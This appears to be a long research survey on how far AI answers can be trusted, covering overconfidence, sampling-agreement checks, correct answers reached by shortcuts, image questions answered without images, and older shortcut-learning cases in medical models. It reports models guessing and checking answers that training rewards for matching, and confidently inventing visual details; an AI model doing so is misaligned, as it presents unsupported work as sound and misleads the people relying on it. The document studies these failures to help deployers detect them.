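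Some of the gap between 61.7% and 10.3% probably arises because the model chose its own problems. If a forecaster's estimates are right on average but noisy, its favourite problems will include many that it overrated and few that it underrated, so it will look overconfident on them even if it is unbiased overall. The gap would probably be smaller on tasks that people choose, but an organisation that lets a model propose its own projects should expect the same effect.

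Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a promising reduction for a proof. For instance, it reduced the problem with the 90% forecast to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

### Why hard tasks produce more overconfidence

Overconfidence this large is partly due to question difficulty, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but the gap varied widely between tasks, even for a single model. GPT-4o answered 97% of one set of science questions correctly, with a stated confidence of 92%. On logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam, it answered 36% correctly, with a stated confidence of 86%.

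Those two sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model receives a person's sex and current age. It guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability for any guess.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Real probability |
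|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The real probability rises by 82 points from the hard version to the easy one, but stated confidence rises by only 46. The models adjust to difficulty, but not enough, so they are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence is a noisy signal that follows difficulty less closely than accuracy does.

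Some models may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in more than 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only answers with no such signs, although this left few answers from those two models.

A calibration result depends on the test cases as well as the model. A model may well look too cautious when a deployer measures its calibration on routine cases, but it can still be badly overconfident on the unusual cases where the organisation most wants a warning.

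### The form of the question

In one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, the models judged ready-made answers, of which 52% were true. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in the answers was 96%, and o3's, an OpenAI reasoning model, was 54%. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own earlier one, which may have raised these figures, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers that appear to be theirs.

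The researchers asked six models how confident they were in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, one option at a time. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the options appeared as the user's answers, the average total was still between 135% and 243%, so a good deal of overconfidence remained.

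The difference also appeared in GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, which was 8 to 22 points more confident in answers that appeared to be its own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues removed the list of options, the six original models were still about 8 to 20 points more confident in their own answers. But in the four-option test the experimenters supplied the answers, so a model was often rating an option it would not have chosen. The effect may be larger or smaller for answers a model reaches itself.

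A list of options also makes questions easier. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models medical exam questions with and without the answer choices. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the choices and 50.9% without them. They did not measure confidence, but the hard-easy effect suggests that confidence would fall less than accuracy. A model that is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions could then be overconfident when a clinician asks it for a diagnosis without listing options, so deployers should test calibration with questions in the form staff will use.

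### More reasoning helps up to a point

Some models let the user set how much they reason before they answer. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. The improvement from low to standard is clear, but the difference between standard and high is within the variation between runs.

In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, the five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Their confidence also correlated more strongly with the real probability (0.94, compared with 0.48). The chat models rounded 91% of their figures to a multiple of five, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. But the two groups also differ in size and training, and the reasoning models include those most likely to have memorised the tables.

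Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran a cleaner test by switching reasoning on and off in two sizes of the open model Qwen3, using five sets of mathematics, science and general questions. Reasoning made the models right more often but made their remaining errors more alike. When the smaller model gave two wrong answers to the same competition mathematics problem, they matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The match rate rose in all ten comparisons.

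This matters because a common way to detect errors is to ask the same question repeatedly and look for disagreement.

### Two other signals of doubt

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, but two others don't require the model to report its own confidence. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigned to the chunks of text it generated. Agreement between repeated samples shows whether the model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question.

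| Signal | What it costs | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few extra words per answer | Any user |
| Token probabilities | Almost nothing beyond the answer itself | Anyone who runs an open model; users of a closed model only if its provider returns the probabilities |
| Agreement between samples | Roughly ten times as much for ten samples, plus the work of comparing them | Any user who can repeat a query with some randomness in the answers |

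Providers often restrict access to token probabilities. Michael and colleagues could get only the five most likely tokens at each step from GPT-4o, and nothing usable from o3 or the DeepSeek models. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, they found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. However, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which distorts the comparison. Once a model has written "therefore the answer is C", the probability it assigns to C as its final answer is close to 1, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

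Stated confidence can be a worse guide to accuracy than token probabilities when it hardly varies. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested a small model, Gemma 3 4B, that stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers to trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, little better than chance, while a measure based on token probabilities reached 0.701. Token probabilities can also mislead. In the smaller Qwen3 model that Althoubi tested, a high probability for the answer indicated that it was correct when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on.

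Cacioli then tried to train the small model to state better figures, using its success rate over ten attempts at each question as the target. The preregistered version failed because he had kept only questions that the model usually got right, so the training data contained almost no examples of low confidence. When he added the other questions, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose to 0.774. However, the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%. Training can evidently improve stated confidence, but this was an unplanned second attempt on one small model, and the loss of accuracy is a serious drawback.

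### Semantic entropy

Agreement between samples is easy to count when the answer is a letter or a number, but in ordinary text two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, therefore groups answers by meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure. The user samples several answers to one question, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The user then calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

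*HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula, in which p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a lease ends. Seven answers mean 30 June, though some read "the last day of June". Two mean 31 July and one means 31 December. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. H would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same date, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they gave ten different dates. A high value is a warning sign, and this measure would have flagged DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

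Generating the samples takes most of the compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical method that estimates semantic entropy from fewer samples. Long outputs are also difficult, because two versions of a ten-page report will never mean exactly the same thing, so someone has to break them into separate claims before comparing them.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, so it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. Suppose the system in the lease example had supplied an outdated lease. All ten answers would give the old date, and H would be 0, just as it would be if all ten were correct.

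In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers from four open models and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They tested how well several signals distinguished correct answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two sets of questions. "Own verdict" is the probability that the model gives to the word "true" when asked whether its answer is correct.

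| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Errors that repeat every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Own verdict | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the three at detecting errors that vary and the worst at detecting errors that repeat. Its score on repeated errors can fall below 0.5 because those errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary a little. A reviewer who used it to choose what to check would then look at correct answers before the errors.

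Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many that repeated, or slightly more. They tested the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, which are now old. If the trend holds in newer models, agreement between samples will become a weaker safeguard as models improve, because a growing share of their remaining errors will repeat. Althoubi's results with reasoning suggest the same.

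How often users encounter such errors depends on the task. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 5.24% of 23,170 observations were highly consistent and wrong. The test altered each question, for example by rewording it or reordering the options. In 78% of these errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three versions, so rephrasing the question would not have exposed the mistake. The problem can be much worse on very hard science questions. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed, though the data came from students' separate runs and nobody recorded the exact model versions.

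Some published figures can mislead readers into thinking that agreement between a model's sampled answers is an almost infallible sign of accuracy. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but he counted how many of the ten were correct, which requires the answer key. Deployers don't have the answer key, so they can count only how many samples agree.

Asking a different model is more useful than sampling the same one again. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Asking a second model costs little more than one extra sample if the models are of similar size and price. A second model helps less in a case like the lease, where both models would read the same outdated document and probably give the same wrong date.

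## How often are correct answers reached for the wrong reasons?

Comparing two models' answers can reveal an error that one of them makes repeatedly, but not whether a correct answer was reached for the wrong reasons. To count such answers, researchers either read the model's written reasoning or remove the evidence it was supposed to use and check whether it still answers correctly. Their published rates range from about 2% to 69%.

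### Solution hacking

Ren and colleagues, whose model found six primes by search, call this behaviour solution hacking. Under their definition, the final answer is correct, but at an essential step the model replaces the reasoning that the problem tests with a shortcut that does not establish the answer. They apply three tests:

- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
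- Does the method bypass the ability in question? It isn't enough that it differs from the reference solution.
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

One problem was to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length. The model got stuck on the tension, wrote "Given time constraints, let's recall known fact", gave from memory that the curve is a parabola, and added two lines of justification. The answer was right, but the problem tested whether the model could derive the curve from the law of elasticity.

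The table gives the kinds of shortcut and their share of the solutions that an automatic judge flagged in each subject.

| Kind | What the model does | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a number by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, sometimes stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
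| Formula guessing | Asserts a formula and checks or adjusts it | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes a plausible answer and checks that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

These shares are rough, because when the first version of the judge and an expert both flagged a solution, they named the same kind of shortcut only 48% of the time.

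### Unproved answers and unexpected methods

The six primes are a poor example of solution hacking, because the search isn't a hack by the third test. Ren and colleagues object that the search "verifies only that the discovered candidate matches the given product". But a matching product is enough to prove the factorisation, and the model had tested every odd number in the range, which showed that the six were consecutive.

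In a much more worrying chemistry case, the model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, checked that the figure fitted, and stopped without calculating the figure for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). The answer was right and both of those salts would have failed the check, but the model had no grounds for excluding them. Thallium hydrogen phosphate is also 81% metal, because its negative ion has almost the same mass as sulphate. Unless something else in the problem excluded that salt, the check could not have distinguished it from the sulphate.

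The two methods also fail differently. If the six primes had been outside the range that the model searched, no product would have matched, so the failure would have been detectable. If the salt had been the hydrogen phosphate, the model could have given the wrong name even though its check succeeded. Someone who has to accept or reject an answer should therefore ask whether the working proves it, and can ignore whether the method was the expected one. The method matters for predicting how the model will do on other problems, which is the purpose of benchmark scores.

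Ren and colleagues' figures combine unproved answers with answers proved by an unexpected method. Including the proved answers probably doesn't change the totals much, because numerical search and enumeration, the methods most likely to end in a conclusive check, make up only about 11% of the flagged solutions across the three subjects.

Answers that rely on remembered formulas are harder to classify. The written work doesn't prove the answer, but a reviewer can often look the formula up, and recall is a legitimate method in much office work. When Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their judge on general-knowledge questions, it flagged 75.5% of the answers, even though the task was only to recall facts.

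### Rates by difficulty and by model

The automatic judge is a panel of three models that vote on each solution without seeing the reference answer. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard expert-level questions. These rates cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers, although the definition requires a correct one. The rates for the two harder sets also include weaker models that were not tested on the textbook problems. With only the strongest version from each model family, the rates still rise, but less steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

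The main results cover 3,528 solutions to the two harder sets. The third column of figures comes closest to measuring the share of correct answers that were reached for the wrong reasons.

| Model | Accuracy | Flagged, all solutions | Flagged, correct answers only | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
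| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
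| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The judge flagged roughly one in five correct answers from the stronger models as suspect, which is enough to change how those models rank. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, but Kimi K3 gave more correct answers that the judge did not flag.

The lowest figure, Gemini's 8.2%, is partly a result of the voting rule. The panel consists of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and no model judges its own solutions. The panel therefore flags a member's solution only if both other members vote to flag it, whereas other models' solutions need two votes out of three. Among models judged by the full panel, Kimi K3 has the lowest figure, 11.0%. Ren and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.7-Max, the model with the third-lowest rate in the table.

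Newer versions of a model usually take fewer shortcuts. With one outside judge for each family, the share flagged for shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. It then rose to 35.2% in Claude Opus 4.8, so a deployer can't assume an upgrade will help.

Ren and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that models learn to guess and check because training rewards a matching final answer however the model found it. They tested instructions that forbid shortcuts and let the model decline to answer. On hard problems, the strictest version cut the flagged share from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy came from flagged answers. However, the same expert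 labels shaped both the instructions and the judge, so the judge may favour solutions written to those instructions.

### How far to trust the judge

To test the judge, specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, one specialist per solution. The judge agreed with them 75.4% of the time. Labelling every solution clean would have matched their labels about 65% of the time, so the judge is useful but far from reliable. It caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts the specialists confirmed, a recall of 0.61, and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. Recall was 0.76 in mathematics but only 0.44 in chemistry, where detecting a shortcut often means working out the rival compounds.

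In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number is 23² × 1867. An early version of the judge accepted the false claim. An expert found it by doing the arithmetic.

The experts found shortcuts in 35.2% of the sample, but this is not an estimate of how common shortcuts are, because Ren and colleagues chose the sample to contain plenty of them. For each model and subject, they aimed for 17 solutions that an earlier judge had flagged and 17 that it had passed, and ended up with 107 flagged and 193 passed. The experts confirmed about 63% of the flagged solutions and found shortcuts in about 21% of the others. With 200 flagged and 100 passed solutions from the same models, they would have found shortcuts in about 49% of the sample. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), which samples reasoning in a similar way, explicitly warns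 against reading its rates as rates for the whole collection.

Ren and colleagues call all their figures lower bounds because the judge missed more shortcuts (40) than it raised false alarms (32). But that balance depends on how common shortcuts are. If 150 of 1,000 solutions used one, a judge with the same error rates would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag 143 of the other 850, so it would report a rate of 23.5% when the true rate was 15%. It would overestimate the rate whenever the true rate was below about 30%.

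However, those error rates also come from the enriched sample and probably overstate false alarms. The judge flagged only 2.2% of the textbook solutions, so it can't have wrongly flagged anywhere near 17% of the clean ones.

A better correction uses the share of flags that experts confirmed and the share of passed solutions in which they found shortcuts, because neither share depends on how many flagged and passed solutions were sampled. In physics, the earlier judge flagged about 13% of the three strongest models' solutions. The experts confirmed 53.6% of its flags and found shortcuts in 16.7% of the solutions it had passed, so the corrected rate is 0.536 × 13% + 0.167 × 87%, or about 22%. Ren and colleagues also report corrected rates of 37% for mathematics and 38% for chemistry, although the same calculation with their published subject averages gives about 33% for each. With either set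 of figures, the judge seems to undercount shortcuts on hard problems, but these corrections rest on about a hundred labelled solutions per subject.

### Image questions without the images

Vision-language models take images as well as text. Leaving out the image is a simple way to test whether such a model uses it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a car's number plate as BYR 3342 and said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) reports similar rates, from 57.3% to 75.0%, for 14 models on a wider range of questions.

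These are confident errors, but on a multiple-choice test the same behaviour can lead a model to a correct answer based on an image it has imagined. The table shows how three models scored on three benchmarks with and without the images. MicroVQA has questions about microscopy, MedXpertQA-MM has medical questions, and MMMU-Pro has questions from 30 academic subjects.

| | MicroVQA, with / without | MedXpertQA-MM, with / without | MMMU-Pro, with / without |
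|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% / 43.8% | 65.5% / 43.9% | 76.0% / 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% / 44.9% | 65.9% / 49.2% | 68.0% / 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% / 32.1% | 77.8% / 37.9% | 81.0% / 44.6% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 20% | 25% |

MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve, but the three models still answered nearly half of its questions correctly without the images.

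Asadi and colleagues report that, across six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. This somewhat overstates the problem, because a model that scores 60% on five-option questions would keep a third of its accuracy by guessing at random. They also claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy that images added. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, where it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

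Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the benchmark ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that looked as though they came from reading an X-ray.

The human baseline in this comparison is weaker than it sounds. In *ReXVQA* (2025), three radiology residents, who were still in training, each read 200 cases, and the best scored 77.27%. Asadi and colleagues probably used these results. If so, their model beat trainees on a small sample.

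### How a question gives away its answer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined six sets of medical image questions for clues that gave away the answers. Open models averaged 62.6% with the image, question and answer options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. Exam writers tend to use more words for the right option. If three options are "pneumonia", "normal" and "oedema", and the fourth describes a collapsed left lung with the heart pushed to the right, a model can choose the fourth without seeing the image.

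Wang and colleagues confirmed that the models used such cues by editing the options while keeping the medical content the same. Removing differences in length between the options lowered accuracy by 6.6 points across 306 questions. Removing absolute words such as "never" and "always", which make wrong options easy to dismiss, lowered it by 3.5 points. Images can also reveal the answer, for example through a printed label or an arrow drawn on the scan.

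When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks than when they left the image out without telling it. They think the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as though the image were there. Whatever the cause, a benchmark designer who tests for leaks by asking a model to guess will miss some.

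Training may do little to discourage models from ignoring images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proves that ignoring the image makes a model do worse in training only by the amount of information the image adds beyond the question. If most answers can be guessed from the question alone, that penalty is tiny. Across the ten domains tested, the image improved accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points.

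Removing questions that models can answer without the image creates a different bias. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of their three models had answered correctly this way, which removed about three-quarters of each benchmark. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, worse than random guessing. The filter keeps a question only if all three models guessed wrong from the text, so the remaining questions tend to have misleading wording. Wang and colleagues' filtered set of 1,000 questions, on which models without the image score 5.2%, probably has the same bias. Scores on such sets understate how well the models can interpret images.

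### Testing whether the answer depended on the image

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested more directly whether models use the image by asking the same question with a different X-ray. If a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether there is fluid around the lung, it should answer "no" when the X-ray comes from a patient without any.

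One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to everything. Four other systems did respond to the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when given a new X-ray that called for the opposite answer. Their accuracy therefore overstates how well they can recognise a finding. These systems read X-rays poorly, so some of the unchanged answers will have been misreadings of the second X-ray, and the result doesn't show that half of their correct answers had nothing to do with the image.

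The choice of test cases made an even larger difference. In one block of questions, the patient always had the condition named in the question, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. A text-only model scored 91.8% on this block, more than any of the vision-language models that responded to the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two board-certified radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. Lotfinia and colleagues also found that the systems were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the relevant part of the X-ray than in correct answers that did not, so stated confidence would not have helped a reviewer tell them apart.

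### Flawed steps in small models

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports the highest published rate. Advani collected 10,734 step-by-step solutions from three small open models on school mathematics, science questions, and questions that require combining several facts. Three language models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani called a solution flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

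| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Science | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| Combining facts | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

The figures are the share of correct answers that had flawed reasoning. Advani gives the example of a model that calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and writes the result as 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but the two errors cancel out and 12 is the correct answer. An office that relied on this model to calculate percentages would soon get a wrong answer.

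But the averaging rule doesn't measure whether the reasoning supports the answer. One wrong step in a four-step solution gives a score of 0.75, which counts as flawed even if the answer doesn't depend on that step. A ten-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.9 and passes, even if the answer does depend on it. Advani acknowledges that averaging can miss such failures. Averaging also makes the rate depend on a model's style. Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest rate despite being relatively strong, and Advani suggests that its longer explanations gave it more chances to make mistakes.

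These rates do not carry over to frontier models. The three models have seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and both they and the models that scored them are several generations old. Advani limits his conclusions to these models and tasks. For example, he found that asking the models to critique or verify their own work usually made their reasoning worse, but he notes that this may not be true of larger models.

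A newer model did much better by a different measure. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models checked Nemotron 3 Super's solutions to problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. Correct solutions averaged 0.99 defects, including 0.17 that the panel rated fatal, so at most 17% of them contained a fatal defect. Wrong solutions averaged 2.31 fatal defects.

### Why the estimates differ

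Difficulty explains part of the range, but the form of the answer may matter as much. Ren and colleagues' judge flagged 42% of solutions to HLE mathematics problems but only 16% on PHYBench, a physics set that is also among the hardest. PHYBench asks for formulas, which are difficult to guess and check. When the answer is a whole number, a model can try one number after another. On image questions, the rate depends heavily on how much the wording reveals about the answer.

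Checking for wrong steps also flags different solutions than checking for shortcuts. Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on 226 solutions with correct answers, which their judge had already labelled as clean or as shortcuts. The checker found errors in 53% of the clean solutions and none in 15% of the shortcuts. The two checks can disagree because a shortcut such as a numerical search can be carried out without error, and an honest derivation can contain a slip that doesn't affect the result. Advani's rates would probably have been lower if he had counted only flaws that left the answer unsupported.

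Judges can disagree even when they use the same definition. On one sample of 300 solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8% and GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, people and models rating the same reasoning in eleven languages agreed on whether answers were right but not on why the reasoning had failed.

A correct final answer also makes some judges lenient. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), researchers planted errors in mathematical solutions and gave them to three judges. The judges had accepted between 90% and 98% of the original solutions, and they accepted the flawed ones almost as often when the final answer was still correct. When the researchers changed only the final number, acceptance fell to 18%, 34% and 71%. Studies that rely on judges like these will undercount correct answers with faulty reasoning.

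## Is a good record enough to trust answers nobody can explain?

Few deployers know how their AI system reaches its answers, but most can get a record of its test results. A good record justifies trusting future answers only if whatever produced the correct answers also works on the new cases. That assumption is not safe for hard problems. On those, Ren and colleagues' judge suspected a shortcut in about one in five of the stronger models' correct answers.

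### The arithmetic of a shortcut

Take an invented system that answers yes-or-no questions with the help of a cue. It is right 98% of the time when the cue holds, meaning that the cue points to the right answer. When the cue doesn't hold, the system is right 50% of the time, like a coin toss. If c is the share of cases in which the cue holds, then:

accuracy = 0.98 × c + 0.50 × (1 − c) = 0.50 + 0.48 × c

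| | Cue holds in | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 94% of cases | 0.94 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.50 | 95.1% |
| New site | 40% of cases | 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.50 | 69.2% |

The same system makes about 49 errors per thousand cases in the test and 308 at the new site.

A bigger test would not have revealed the problem. Increasing the number of test cases from 1,000 to 10,000 narrows the margin of error from about 1.3 percentage points either way to about 0.4, but both margins are centred on 95.1%, which is the wrong figure for the new site.

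Breaking the results down by whether the cue works would have helped. The cue fails in only 60 of 1,000 test cases, but those 60 produce about 30 of the 49 errors. A tester who knew the cue could see that the system only guesses when it fails, but one who didn't might find no obvious pattern in the errors.

The drop can be larger than in this example, which assumes that the system guesses when the cue fails. If the cue points to the wrong answer and the system follows it, accuracy on those cases could be close to zero.

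### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Two older medical cases show how this happens. Both involve models far simpler than current ones, which made the shortcuts easier to find.

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors. (AUROC here is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived.)

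The project also trained a less accurate system that produced rules people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where effective treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. But a hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have denied them the care that kept them alive.

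An ordinary accuracy test could not have exposed the problem. Test patients with asthma came from the same data and had received the same intensive care, so the rule made predictions about them more accurate. The team noticed the problem only because they could read the rule. They inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. This is very likely, although Caruana and colleagues report no direct check.

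The team knew ways to fix the networks' error about asthma, such as retraining them without that factor. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other errors the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

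The harm remained a prediction because nobody used the networks to decide on patients' care. Caruana and colleagues also report no test on data from other hospitals.

About twenty years later, they returned to one of the datasets with a more accurate kind of readable model. It gives each factor, and some pairs of factors, a separate risk score that a doctor can see as a graph. The model adds the scores to a baseline and converts the total, s, into a probability:

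p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds about 0.35, so a patient of that age with average scores on everything else has a risk of about 14%. Being under 50 subtracts about 0.25, which gives a risk of about 8%.

This model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but doctors could correct this error by deleting or redrawing one graph. The model also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern, although they had deliberately chosen models they could read.

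Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under normal care, and asthma patients do die less often under it. The same predictions become dangerous when a hospital uses them to decide who gets that care.

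### Hospital markings and COVID-19

In 2020 several research groups reported that their neural networks detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks relied on (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

The published systems had typically learned from COVID-positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this setup with 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A system could then pick out the positive images by any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, without detecting any sign of disease. The researchers also built a second collection with images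 from only one region of Spain.

The table gives the AUROC that DeGrave and colleagues measured for each network on new images from its own collection and on images from the other collection.

| Training images | Same collection | Other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| One Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

They say the first drop halved performance. This is about right when measured from 0.5, the score for guessing, because the margin above that score fell from 0.492 to 0.26. A summary by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, says accuracy fell by half, which the figures don't show.

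A model can do poorly at a new hospital without having used a shortcut, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Performance still dropped when they used simpler networks, and when they tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The second result means the drop was not due to infected patients with normal-looking lungs. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted side markers and image edges.

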